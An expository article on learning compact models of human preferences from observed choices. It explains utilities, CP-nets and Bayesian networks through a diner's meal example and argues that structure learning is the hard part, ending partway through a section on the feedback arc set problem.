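# Learning compact models of human preferences from observed choices, and why structure learning is the hard part

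## What is a compact model of preferences?

A compact model of preferences describes what a person prefers and is much shorter than a ranking of everything the person could choose. Decision analysts, economists and computer scientists build such models because most options have several features. For example, a flight has a price, a departure time and an airline, and a traveller may care about all of them. Recommender systems and online product configurators use these models to suggest options. Researchers who hope to infer what people value from their behaviour face the same modelling problem on a larger scale.

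An *attribute* is one of the features that describe an option, and an *outcome* is a complete option, with a value for every attribute. Each new attribute multiplies the number of outcomes. Three attributes with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes, which a person could rank, without ties, in 8! = 40,320 ways. Twenty such attributes give 1,048,576 outcomes. Nobody can write out a ranking that long, and a shop won't observe enough choices to reconstruct it outcome by outcome. A short description exists only if the preferences have some regularity. The models below all rely on the same regularity, which is that for many people and many kinds of option, most attributes may not affect how the person values the others.

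One small example illustrates all of these models. A diner orders a meal with a main course (fish or meat), a wine (white or red) and a dessert (cake or fruit). The diner prefers fish to meat and cake to fruit, regardless of the rest of the meal. The preferred wine depends on the main course: white with fish and red with meat. This example closely resembles the dinner in *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2004), where the choice of wine depends on the soup.

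### When one preference depends on another

Brafman and Domshlak's *Preference Handling* calls this regularity *preferential independence*. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the person's preference over the values of that group stays the same whatever values the other attributes take. The diner's preference for cake is independent of the main course and the wine, but the preference over wines depends on the main course, because changing from fish to meat reverses it.

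Preferential independence can hold in one direction only, unlike independence in probability theory, which is symmetric. A diner might prefer fish to meat with either white or red wine, but choose the wine according to the main course. The diner's preference over main courses is then independent of the wine, while the preference over wines depends on the main course. Brafman and Domshlak give the example of a car buyer who always prefers the cheaper of two cars of the same brand, so the preference over price is independent of brand. The same buyer prefers Toyota among cheap cars and BMW among expensive ones, so the preference over brand depends on price.

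There is also a conditional version: once the main course is fixed, the diner's preference over wines does not change with the dessert.

*A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) defines one attribute as dependent on another if, in at least one setting of all the others, changing the second reverses a preference between two values of the first. A single reversal therefore establishes dependence, whereas independence must hold in every setting of the other attributes. With twenty two-valued attributes, the diner could compare white wine with red in 524,288 settings of the other nineteen.

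### Utilities: additive and generalized additive

A utility function attaches a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Without any restriction, the meal needs a table of eight numbers. An *additive utility* replaces that table with one small table per attribute:

u(meal) = u₁(main) + u₂(wine) + u₃(dessert)

For n two-valued attributes this takes 2n numbers instead of 2ⁿ, so 40 instead of 1,048,576 when n is 20.

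An additive utility cannot represent this diner. Ranking white above red with fish requires u₁(fish) + u₂(white) > u₁(fish) + u₂(red), so u₂(white) > u₂(red). Ranking red above white with meat requires u₂(red) > u₂(white), which contradicts the first condition. Brafman and Domshlak use the example of hot drinks, where an additive utility implies that anyone who prefers milk in coffee must also prefer it in tea. If milk improves the coffee more than sugar does, it must also improve the tea more than sugar does.

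That last condition is easy to overlook because attributes can interact without reversing any preference. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013; first published in 1995) describes an agent who assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. The agent always prefers health to illness, but health adds 4 if the agent is wealthy and 2 if the agent is poor. An additive utility can reproduce the order of the four outcomes (for example, with 3, 2, 1 and 0) but not these strengths of preference, which affect choices between gambles. An even gamble between having both and having neither has an expected utility of 2.5, while a gamble that gives all four combinations equal chances has an expected utility of 2, even though the chance of health and the chance of wealth are one half in both.

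A *generalized additive* (GAI) utility allows terms over small groups of attributes, which may overlap. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced the form in the 1960s, and Bacchus and Grove later made it popular in artificial intelligence. For the diner, two terms are enough:

u(meal) = g(main, wine) + h(dessert)

Suppose g is 3 for fish with white wine, 2 for fish with red, 1 for meat with red and 0 for meat with white, and h is 0.5 for cake and 0 for fruit. The best meal is fish, white wine and cake, with a total of 3.5, and the worst is meat, white wine and fruit, with a total of 0.

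The utility built from g and h has four free numbers, compared with three for the additive form and seven for the unrestricted table. Adding a constant to a whole table changes no comparison, so the lowest entry in each table can be fixed at zero, which leaves three free numbers in g and one in h. (Bacchus and Grove count one fewer for the unrestricted table, N − 2 for N outcomes, because the unit of utility is also arbitrary if the only aim is to rank gambles. The unit is no longer arbitrary when choices are noisy, as they are below.) A GAI utility with one group containing every attribute can represent any preferences, but it needs as many numbers as the unrestricted table, so the groups must be small for the model to be compact.

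When groups overlap, the entries of a single table mean little until some convention fixes how the tables share the total utility. If the diner also wanted the dessert to suit the wine, the utility would be g(main, wine) + h(wine, dessert), with wine in both tables. Adding 5 to every white-wine entry in g and subtracting 5 from every white-wine entry in h leaves each meal's total unchanged, but g on its own then seems to show a strong preference for white wine, even with meat. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, use a shift of this kind to show that one utility function has infinitely many such decompositions.

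### CP-nets: orderings without numbers

Many people can rank a few options but would struggle to put a number on each. Boutilier and colleagues designed the *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, with such users in mind. It is a directed graph with a small table for each attribute. An arrow runs to each attribute from every attribute that affects the preference over its values. These are its *parents*. The table then orders the attribute's values, once for each setting of the parents. The diner's CP-net has one arrow, from main course to wine, and four rows:

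- Main course: fish over meat.
- Wine, if the main course is fish: white over red.
- Wine, if the main course is meat: red over white.
- Dessert: cake over fruit.

Each row holds all else being equal, so it applies directly only to a pair of meals that differ in that row's attribute alone. Such a pair is called a *swap*. The eight meals form twelve swaps, and the four rows determine which meal is preferred in each.

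Chains of swaps order other pairs. Fish with red wine beats meat with red wine, which beats meat with white wine, so fish with red beats meat with white if the dessert is the same. But no chain connects fish, white wine and fruit with fish, red wine and cake, because one meal has the better wine, the other has the better dessert, and a CP-net has no weights for trading one against the other. For this diner, the four rows order 22 of the 28 pairs of meals. Of the 40,320 possible rankings, 14 are consistent with those rows, and the GAI utility above gives one of those 14.

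Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, give the size of the largest possible case. With n attributes, m values for each and at most k parents per attribute, an acyclic CP-net has at most

(n − k)mᵏ + (mᵏ − 1)/(m − 1)

rows. (*Acyclic* means that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point.) For twenty two-valued attributes with at most two parents each, that is 75 rows. With no limit on the number of parents it is 1,048,575, and the model is no longer compact in any useful sense.

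The acyclic restriction rules out some ordinary preferences. A second diner, who cares only that the wine matches the food, would prefer white wine with fish and fish with white wine, so the graph would need arrows in both directions between food and wine. Much of the work on learning CP-nets is still limited to acyclic graphs, because they never rank an outcome above itself, as cyclic ones sometimes do.

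### From preferences to the meals people order

Real diners do not choose the same way every time. The *logit choice model* is a standard way to allow for this. It assumes that a person chooses each option on a menu with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(choose a) = exp(u(a)) / [sum of exp(u(b)) over every option b on the menu]

With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, and the probability of choosing one depends only on the difference between their utilities. The diner's utility for fish with white wine is 1 higher than for fish with red, so given those two options, the diner orders white about 73% of the time. Doubling every utility keeps the ranking the same but raises the figure to 88%. The unit therefore matters because it reflects how consistently the person chooses.

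Now let the diner choose from a menu of all eight meals. The model becomes

P(meal) = exp(g(main, wine)) × exp(h(dessert)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over the eight meals. A distribution of this form, proportional to a product of factors that each cover a small group of variables, is a *Markov random field*. A GAI utility combined with logit choice from the full menu is therefore a Markov random field with the same groups and the same four free numbers. Products of probabilities turn into sums when one takes logarithms, and Bacchus and Grove built their account of utility on this analogy. Z is harmless for eight meals, but for twenty attributes it is a sum over a million outcomes.

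A *Bayesian network* describes the same orders with a directed acyclic graph and a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents:

P(meal) = P(main) × P(wine | main) × P(dessert)

With the utilities above, the diner orders fish 88% of the time, white wine with 73% of fish meals, red wine with 73% of meat meals, and cake with 62% of all meals. These four numbers replace the seven that an arbitrary distribution over eight meals would need. The reduction grows with the number of variables. In *Learnability of Parameter-Bounded Bayes Nets*, Bhattacharyya, Choo and colleagues (2024) give an example of a network with five two-valued variables. Two of its probability tables need one number each, two need two each and one needs four, for a total of 10 numbers instead of the 31 that an arbitrary distribution would need.

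The graph has the same arrow from main course to wine as the CP-net's, but the arrow means something different. Here it can be reversed, since P(wine) × P(main | wine) gives exactly the same probabilities, whereas reversing it in the CP-net would misdescribe the diner's preferences.

### Structure and local preferences

Each of these models has two parts. The *dependency structure*, or structure for short, is the record of which attributes affect the person's preferences over which others. The *local preferences* are the orderings or numbers that fill the small tables. (In the two probability models the tables hold factors or frequencies, which stand in for local preferences.)

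| Model | Structure for the meal | What fills the tables | Free entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive utility | No interactions, by assumption | A value for each attribute's settings | 3, but it cannot fit this diner |
| GAI utility | Groups {main, wine} and {dessert} | Entries of g and h | 4 |
| CP-net | Arrow from main to wine | One ordering per row | 4 |
| Markov random field | Groups {main, wine} and {dessert} | Entries of the two factors | 4 |
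| Bayesian network | Arrow between main and wine, either way | Probabilities | 4 |

Each model therefore defines interaction between attributes slightly differently. In the GAI utility, fish is worth 3 more than meat with white wine but only 1 more with red. Main course and wine share a group because each changes how much the other matters. The CP-net records only reversals of preference. It has an arrow into wine because the preferred wine depends on the main course, but none into main course because fish is preferred with either wine.

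*Structure learning* means finding the structure from data. Fitting the local preferences means filling in the tables once the structure is given.

### What kinds of choice a learner might see

For most purposes, the most informative single observation is a swap, a choice between two options that differ in only one feature. If the diner chooses fish, white wine and cake over fish, red wine and cake, we learn that they prefer white wine with that meal. We don't learn whether they would still prefer white with a different main course.

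A choice is harder to interpret when the options differ in several attributes. Suppose the diner chooses fish, white wine and fruit over fish, red wine and cake. The diner may care more about the wine than the dessert, or may like fruit.

Choosing one meal from a menu of eight amounts to comparing the chosen meal with each of the other seven, but it gives no direct evidence about how the person ranks those seven. The analyst also has to know what was on the menu.

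Purchase records often list what people bought but not what they turned down. *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*, by Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin, describes the data available in many settings this way. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, by Gimenez and Mengin, uses a car maker's sales history. It points out that businesses have sales records but do not commonly store pairwise comparisons, and that asking customers for comparisons burdens them. A sale is weak evidence of any one buyer's preferences, since advertising, a special offer or an empty shelf may have decided it. Gimenez and Mengin assume only that the higher a buyer ranks a product, the more likely they are to buy it. Sales records usually pool many buyers, so a model fitted to them describes a population.

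Shortages can reveal preferences that a person's usual choices don't. If a diner always orders fish, the restaurant never learns which wine they prefer with meat, however many meals it records. It can learn this on an evening when the kitchen has no fish and the diner orders meat instead. In *Learning Probabilistic CP-nets from Observations of Optimal Items*, Bigot, Mengin and Zanuttini use sales from periods when some options were unavailable to fill in such table entries.

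### Too little data, or too much computation

Learning can be difficult for two separate reasons. *Sample complexity* is the number of observations needed to learn a model to a given accuracy, regardless of computing time. *Computational difficulty* is how long it takes to find the right model once the observations have been collected. Problems with severe computational difficulty are usually called *NP-hard*. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class of search problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many instances of an NP-hard problem may be easy.

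A problem can need little data and still be hard to compute. In a sudoku, a couple of dozen printed digits determine the whole solution, but finding it can take impractically long on a large enough grid. Gimenez and Mengin prove that learning CP-nets from sales records is hard in this way. If the number of parents and the number of values per attribute are fixed, the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. Yet finding the CP-net that best fits the records is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. Bhattacharyya and colleagues find a similar split for Bayesian networks. A number of samples roughly proportional to the size of the network is enough, but finding a small network that represents a known distribution is NP-hard even when one is guaranteed to exist.

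### The claim

Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning*, write that determining a network's parameters is "generally much easier than recovering the graph accurately". Gimenez and Mengin likewise write that when the graph is known, the probability tables come from counting simple frequencies, but finding the best graph is NP-hard. The number of possible graphs helps explain the difficulty, since three variables allow 25 directed acyclic graphs and eight allow more than 780 billion.

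Both statements are about Bayesian networks. The claim to be tested is that the same is true of preferences in general, so that finding out which attributes interact is the hard part of learning what a person prefers, and learning the local preferences is easy once that structure is known. "Hard" could mean needing a lot of data or a lot of computation, and the answer could change with the kind of choices observed. For the diner, the hard part would be discovering that the preference for wine depends on the main course and that there are no other dependencies, and filling in the four rows afterwards should be easy.

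## How are local preferences fitted once the structure is known?

Suppose the restaurant already knows that the diner's choice of wine depends on the main course and that nothing else interacts. It still has to fill in a few small tables from the diner's choices. For most models, this takes only counting or a well-behaved optimisation. The most surprising exception is the simplest structure, in which no attribute depends on any other.

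### Filling tables by counting

A Bayesian network is the easiest case. Suppose the restaurant has records of 100 meals:

| Main course | White wine | Red wine | Total | Estimated chance of white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 64 | 24 | 88 | 0.73 |
| Meat | 3 | 9 | 12 | 0.25 |

If p is the chance of white wine with fish, the log-likelihood of the wines in the 88 fish meals is 64 log p + 24 log(1 − p). This is highest at p = 64/88, or 0.73, so the best estimate is the observed frequency. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) gives the same rule for any network with a fixed structure. The log-likelihood is a sum with one term for each table, so one can fit each table separately. As *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) points out, this works only if every record is complete.

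Counting takes little computing time, but it can still give poor estimates when data are scarce. The diner ordered meat only 12 times, so the estimate of 0.25 for white wine with meat has a standard error of about 0.125, compared with 0.05 for the fish row. Each extra two-valued parent doubles the number of rows that share the same 100 meals, and some rows may get none. A common remedy is to add one imaginary order of each wine to every row, which changes the estimate for the meat row from 3/12 to 4/14 and gives an empty row a value of 1/2.

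A CP-net is just as easy to fit from swaps. Once the parents are known, each swap belongs to exactly one row, so four error-free swaps, one per row, complete this diner's CP-net.

If the diner sometimes chooses inconsistently, the majority choice in each row gives the CP-net that disagrees with the fewest swaps. With the utilities from the previous section, the diner picks white over red with fish 73% of the time, so a row fitted from a single swap would be wrong 27% of the time, and one fitted from the majority of eleven swaps about 5%. With three wines, the majorities can form a cycle, such as white over rosé, rosé over red and red over white. The ordering with the fewest disagreements can still be found by trying all six, however many other attributes a meal has.

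### Fitting utilities to noisy choices

Utilities take more than counting, because a single choice can involve several table entries. Consider only fish meals. Let *a* be the extra utility of white wine over red, and *c* the extra utility of cake over fruit. Suppose the diner faces each of these choices 40 times:

| First option | Second option | Difference in utility | Times the diner took the first |
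|---|---|---|---|
| White wine and fruit | Red wine and cake | a − c | 25 |
| White wine and cake | Red wine and fruit | a + c | 33 |
| Cake, with either wine | Fruit, with the same wine | c | 24 |

Under the logit choice model, taking the first option 25 times out of 40 suggests that a − c = ln(25/15) = 0.51, and taking it 33 times out of 40 suggests that a + c = ln(33/7) = 1.55. Together these give a = 1.03 and c = 0.52, even though the options differed in both wine and dessert each time. The choices between cake and fruit alone suggest a lower value, c = ln(24/16) = 0.41. Maximum likelihood fits all three sets of choices together and gives a = 1.02 and c = 0.47. The expected counts are then 25.3, 32.7 and 24.7, close to the observed 25, 33 and 24.

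A computer can find this compromise by starting from any values and repeatedly moving uphill, because the log-likelihood is concave and so has no lower peaks where the search could stop. Each choice adds −log(1 + exp(−d)) to the log-likelihood, where d is the utility of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. The function log(1 + eᵛ) is convex, and *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) uses this to show that the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model is convex too. The same argument applies to additive and GAI utilities because d is calculated by adding and subtracting table entries. Larger groups of attributes add more numbers to estimate, but the log-likelihood stays concave. It is also concave for menus with more than two options, provided utility is linear in the parameters. Bierlaire's notes on logit estimation credit that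 result to Daniel McFadden's 1974 work.

Concavity doesn't guarantee a finite estimate. If the diner chose white over red with fish ten times out of ten, every increase in *a* would raise the likelihood. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, proved by Ford in 1957, for a finite estimate in a model with one utility per option. However the options are split into two groups, each group must contain an option that has beaten one in the other group. If the data fail this condition, the analyst can add a penalty for large values. A penalty of a²/2, for example, gives a = 1.63 after ten choices out of ten, which means an 84% chance of white. The data clearly favour white, but the size of the estimate depends partly on the penalty.

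### Fitting utilities to consistent choices

If the diner never makes an error, each choice becomes an inequality. Choosing white wine and fruit over red wine and cake means that a > c. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) turns each comparison into a linear constraint on the utility's terms, requiring the chosen option's utility to exceed the other's by at least 1. Any positive margin would do, since the unit is arbitrary. Once the groups of attributes are fixed, checking whether some utility satisfies all the constraints is a linear programme, solvable in polynomial time. An additive utility is the special case in which every group contains one attribute.

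If no utility satisfies the constraints, the chosen groups of features cannot explain the choices. In one of Gilbert and colleagues' examples, four features are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, but having the first three together subtracts 10. No additive utility reproduces the resulting ranking. Adding one term for those three features is enough, which gives five terms in total, while a model with terms for every group of up to three features would need 14.

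Many utilities may fit the same consistent choices. Gilbert and colleagues describe a person who prefers feature 4 to feature 3, feature 3 to feature 2, and feature 2 to feature 1. Values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 for features 1 to 4 fit these comparisons, as do 1, 3, 4 and 5. With the first set of values, features 1 and 4 together beat features 2 and 3 by 6 to 5, but with the second they lose by 6 to 7. Gilbert and colleagues' method predicts a preference only when it holds in all the simplest models that explain the data. For any one set of groups, another linear programme can check whether the preference holds under every utility that fits.

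*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that this gap between predicting choices and recovering values is general. If answers are error-free, the number of comparisons needed to predict answers to new ones from the same distribution grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. But for many distributions, no polynomial number of comparisons is enough to recover the weights.

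Errors can make the weights easier to find. In the example above, the diner's 15 choices of red wine and cake show roughly how much larger *a* is than *c*, whereas perfectly consistent choices would show only that it is larger. Ge and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and colleagues that, under the Bradley-Terry model, one can estimate the weights efficiently if the comparisons vary enough in every direction. But errors can make prediction much harder. If every pair is nearly tied, the answers are close to coin tosses, and Ge and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the required accuracy. They avoid this by assuming that near-ties are not too common.

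An analyst who can question the diner directly can instead fit a GAI utility one table at a time, as Braziunas and Boutilier do. If wine appears in both g(main, wine) and h(wine, dessert), the analyst fits g by holding the dessert at a default, such as fruit, and asking about gambles between the best and worst combinations of main course and wine. If the diner finds fish with red wine as good as a 60% chance of the best combination and a 40% chance of the worst, its local value is 0.6. Attributes that share no group with main course or wine can't affect the answer, so the questions can leave them out. A few questions about complete meals then put the tables on a common scale. Braziunas and Boutilier found the method fast enough for interactive use on a problem with 26 variables.

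### When the menu contains every combination

A Markov random field also has a concave log-likelihood, but computing it can be very slow because the normalising sum Z changes whenever a table entry does, and Z has a million terms for twenty attributes. For some structures, such as chains and trees, the sum breaks into small pieces. For general graphs with loops, Pensar, Xu and colleagues (2019) write in *High-dimensional structure learning of binary pairwise Markov networks* that exact likelihood methods are limited to small numbers of variables.

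The usual alternative is the *pseudo-likelihood*, which the statistician Julian Besag introduced in the 1970s. It replaces the probability of a whole meal with the product of the probabilities of each part given the rest:

P(fish | white, cake) × P(white | fish, cake) × P(cake | fish, white)

Z cancels out of each factor of the pseudo-likelihood. For example, P(white | fish, cake) is exp(3) / [exp(3) + exp(2)], or 0.73, which is also the chance that a diner having fish and cake picks white wine over red when those are the only two options. The pseudo-likelihood therefore treats each recorded meal as a set of swaps, one per attribute, in which the diner chose that meal over the same meal with one attribute changed. For twenty two-valued attributes, computing it takes 40 exponentials per meal, instead of the more than a million needed to compute Z.

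Pensar and colleagues explain that the pseudo-likelihood is concave, that each attribute's factor is a logistic regression on the other attributes, and that the estimates approach the true values as the data grow. But according to *A review on statistical inference methods for discrete Markov random fields* (2017), the estimates generally have a larger variance than those from the full likelihood. *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling* (2026) adds that a Bayesian analysis based on the pseudo-likelihood typically understates the uncertainty. One likely reason is that the pseudo-likelihood treats twenty swaps read off a single meal as if they were independent choices.

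The form of the records also affects how easily the model can be fitted. Suppose the restaurant kept only totals for each dish and each pair of dishes, and deleted the individual orders. If interactions involve only pairs, accurate totals determine the table entries. But *Hardness of parameter estimation in graphical models* (Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah, 2014) proves that, unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the entries from such totals for every graph, even when the graph is given. Few computer scientists believe that RP = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. *Computational Implications of Reducing Data to Sufficient Statistics* (2014) proves a similar result. The deleted orders held no further statistical information about the table entries, but the restaurant needed them to compute the pseudo-likelihood.

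### When an attribute is missing from the records

The concavity results assume that the records include every attribute in the model. That assumption fails if, for example, the diner's tastes change when a guest is present but the receipts don't mention guests. *Generative Flow Networks* describes the standard approach to such missing values, expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating them from the current tables and refitting the tables to those estimates. This procedure may stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest.

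Such peaks can exist because the log-likelihood isn't concave if guests matter. Swapping the labels of the two kinds of evening, along with their tables, leaves the fit unchanged. If the log-likelihood were concave, the point halfway between the two labellings would fit at least as well. But at that point both kinds of evening have the same table, as if guests made no difference, which fits worse if they do.

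The same problem arises when records from several kinds of customer are pooled. Fang and colleagues write that this is why methods for fitting mixtures of Bradley-Terry models are mostly empirical. Different mixtures can also predict exactly the same choices, and then no amount of data would distinguish them. With two groups of customers, at least five options and comparisons of every pair, this happens only for exceptional values of the utilities.

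### Orderings from general comparisons

The CP-net above was easy to fit because every observation was a swap, but most real choices are between options that differ in several attributes. *The Complexity of Learning Separable Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (Lang and Mengin, 2009) studies how to fit the simplest CP-nets, called *separable*, to such choices. A separable CP-net has no arrows, so the structure is known and only one ordering per attribute is left to find. For a diner whose preferences don't depend on each other, this means finding out whether they prefer fish or meat, white or red wine, and cake or fruit.

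It isn't obvious what it means for these orderings to fit a comparison between two very different meals. Lang and Mengin consider three standards.

The strictest requirement is that the orderings imply every comparison. A separable CP-net ranks one meal above another only if the first has the better value for every attribute in which they differ. Each comparison therefore settles which value is better for each of those attributes, and checking for conflicts takes polynomial time. But people who make trade-offs will fail this test. Lang and Mengin describe someone who wants both wealth and good weather but would choose wealth if they could have only one. No CP-net, with or without arrows, implies all of that person's comparisons.

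*Weak compatibility* requires only that the orderings never contradict a comparison. They contradict it if the losing meal has the better value for every attribute in which the meals differ. So at least one of those attributes must favour the winner:

| Chosen meal | Rejected meal | At least one of these must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fish, white, fruit | Meat, red, cake | Fish over meat; white over red; fruit over cake |
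| Meat, white, cake | Fish, red, fruit | Meat over fish; white over red; cake over fruit |
| Fish, red, cake | Meat, white, fruit | Fish over meat; red over white; cake over fruit |

There are eight possible sets of orderings, and each comparison in the table rules out exactly one, leaving five. With twenty attributes there would be over a million sets. Checking whether a given set agrees with all the comparisons is quick, but finding one that does is NP-complete.

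Lang and Mengin prove this by starting from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions can all be true together, where each condition has three parts joined by "or", such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". They turn each condition into a comparison between two options that differ in exactly those three attributes. In this example, the winner has the value for "true" on x₁ and x₃ and the value for "false" on x₂. Compatible orderings exist exactly when all the conditions can be true together, so a fast way to fit the orderings would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

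*Strong compatibility* requires a single ranking of all the meals that agrees with every ordering and every comparison. If the diner chooses white wine and fruit over red wine and cake one evening and reverses that choice the next, the choices can be weakly but not strongly compatible with a set of orderings. Lang and Mengin suggest the weaker standard may suit records from several people, who may agree on each attribute but make different trade-offs. Deciding whether strongly compatible orderings exist is also NP-complete.

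These are worst-case results. Lang and Mengin point out that existing satisfiability solvers can search for weakly compatible orderings, and these solvers can often handle large problems. Some comparisons in a long list will probably conflict, and the task is then to find the orderings that satisfy as many as possible. This is NP-hard even if no comparison involves more than two attributes, although deciding whether all such comparisons can be satisfied takes only polynomial time.

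Adding known dependencies makes the translation harder. If wine depends on the main course, several chains of swaps may lead from the rejected meal to the chosen one, and at least one swap in each chain must fail. The number of chains can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, so just writing down the conditions may take too long.

### Why weights and swaps avoid the problem

An additive utility also has no dependencies, yet a linear programme can fit it to the same comparisons in polynomial time. Let *b* be the extra utility of fish over meat. If the diner chooses fish, white wine and fruit over meat, red wine and cake, the additive utility must satisfy one inequality, b + a − c > 0, instead of one of three alternatives. If two utilities both satisfy a list of such inequalities, so does their average, so gradual methods work. There is no midpoint between "white over red" and "red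 over white", so a search over orderings may have to try many combinations.

Assuming an additive utility is more restrictive than requiring compatible orderings, though. Suppose the diner chooses white wine and fruit over red wine and cake when eating fish, but makes the opposite choice when eating meat. No additive utility fits both choices, because *a* would have to be both larger and smaller than *c*. The orderings "white over red" and "cake over fruit" are still strongly compatible with both, since the diner may care more about wine when eating fish. If the linear programme finds a utility, the signs of its weights give compatible orderings, but such orderings may exist even if it finds none.

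Swaps avoid the problem without any assumption about weights. The two meals in a swap differ in one attribute, so the condition has one part and no "or". Choosing cake over fruit, with the same main course and wine, rules out four of the eight sets of orderings, while each comparison in the table above rules out one. If some swaps conflict, a majority vote on each attribute satisfies as many as possible.

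Fitting local preferences is therefore easy when either the data or the model isolates each attribute's contribution to a choice. Swaps isolate it in the data, and an additive utility isolates it in the model by assuming that the contributions add up. When the model uses bare orderings and the data are general comparisons, neither isolates it, and finding the local preferences can be intractable even when the analyst knows that no attributes interact.

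## Why is it hard to find the structure of a Bayesian network?

Suppose the restaurant still has its records of 100 meals but doesn't know which choices depend on which. It has to find the arrows of the Bayesian network as well as fill in the tables. A common approach is to give each possible graph a score and search for the graph with the highest score. The scores are fairly easy to compute, but the search is hard because the arrows must not form a cycle, so the parents one variable can have depend on the parents the others have.

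### Scoring a graph

One obvious score is the log-likelihood of the records, with every table filled in by counting. If wine has no parents, its table holds one number, the overall frequency of white wine (67 meals in 100), and the wines contribute −63.4 to the log-likelihood. Adding an arrow from main course to wine gives the table one row for fish and one for meat, and improves the contribution by 5.1, to −58.3.

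However, an extra arrow never makes the fit worse, because a larger table can repeat the frequencies of a smaller one. The lecture notes *Score-Based Structure Learning* illustrate this with a survey of 10,318 high-school students that covered sex, socioeconomic status, IQ, parental encouragement and college plans. The log-likelihood is highest when "sex" has all four other variables as parents.

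Most scores therefore subtract a penalty for complexity. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) is

BIC(G) = LL(G) − (ln N / 2) × size(G)

where LL(G) is the log-likelihood of the records under graph G, N is the number of records and size(G) is the number of free numbers in the tables. With 100 meals, each number costs 2.3. The arrow from main course to wine adds one number, so it raises the BIC by 5.1 − 2.3 = 2.8, and the restaurant keeps it. Making dessert a second parent of wine would add two more numbers, so it would have to improve the fit by more than 4.6.

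In the student survey, the penalty is 4.6 for each number in a table, and a table for "sex" with all four parents needs 64 numbers. With this penalty, the best parent set is parental encouragement alone.

The penalty can also remove arrows that belong in the graph. With only 25 meals in the same proportions, the arrow from main course to wine would improve the fit by 1.3 but add 1.6 to the penalty, so the best-scoring graph would leave out a real dependency. More meals would fix this problem, but they may not fix the one that most of the rest of this section discusses.

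Like the log-likelihood, BIC is a sum with one term for each variable and its parents:

score(G) = f₁(parents of variable 1) + f₂(parents of variable 2) + … + fₙ(parents of variable n)

Each term is a *local score*. If the number of parents is limited, a computer can calculate all the local scores in advance. With twenty variables and at most two parents each, every variable has 191 possible parent sets, so there are 3,820 local scores. The computer must then choose one parent set for each variable so that the sum is as high as possible and the arrows form no cycle.

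### The number of graphs is not the reason

There are 25 directed acyclic graphs on three variables, 543 on four, 29,281 on five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. That last number is too large to check every graph, but having many candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard.

Allowing cycles would make the search easier, even though it would add candidates. Ten variables would then have 2⁹⁰ possible directed graphs, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷. The computer could find the best one by picking the highest-scoring parent set for each variable separately, because the graph's score is the sum of the scores of these sets and no choice would restrict any other.

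The search is also easy if the analyst knows an order in which every parent comes before its children. Suppose the restaurant knows that diners choose the main course first, then the wine, then the dessert, and that each choice depends only on earlier ones. Then no cycle can form, and the analyst can pick the best parents for each variable from the variables before it. If the number of parents per variable is limited, this takes polynomial time.

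### How acyclicity ties the choices together

Ganian and Korchemna (2026), in *The Complexity of Bayesian Network Learning*, give a small example with four variables. These are the local scores, and every parent set not listed scores zero:

| Variable | Parent sets and their scores | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| a | {b}: 1; {c}: 1; {b, c}: 2 | 2 |
| b | {a}: 1; {c}: 1; {a, c}: 3 | 3 |
| c | {a}: 3; {b}: 2 | 3 |
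| d | {b, c}: 1 | 1 |

If every variable had its best-scoring set of parents, the total would be 9. But the best-scoring parents of *a* are *b* and *c*, and the best-scoring sets for *b* and *c* both include *a*, so the arrows would form a cycle.

Every acyclic graph has at least one order in which parents come before children. Nothing gains from having *d* as a parent, so *d* can come last. That leaves six orders for the other three variables, and the table shows the best scores possible under each:

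| Order | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b, d | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| a, b, c, d | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| b, a, c, d | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| b, c, a, d | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| c, a, b, d | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| c, b, a, d | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The best acyclic graph scores 7. It gives *a* no parents, which loses *a*'s 2 points but lets the other three variables keep their highest-scoring parents. We can't see this from the scores for *a* alone, because the reason for leaving *a* without parents lies in the scores of *b* and *c*.

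It is easy to try every order of four variables, but twenty variables have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Many possible cycles also share arrows, so the best way to break one cycle depends on how the others are broken.

### Why no fast method is likely to exist

The proof of hardness uses the *feedback arc set* problem, which is to decide whether removing at most a given number of arrows from a directed graph can eliminate all its cycles. For example, the arrows a→b, b→c, c→a, b→d and d→a form two cycles. Both include a→b, so removing that arrow is enough. In large graphs with many overlapping cycles, the problem is NP-complete.

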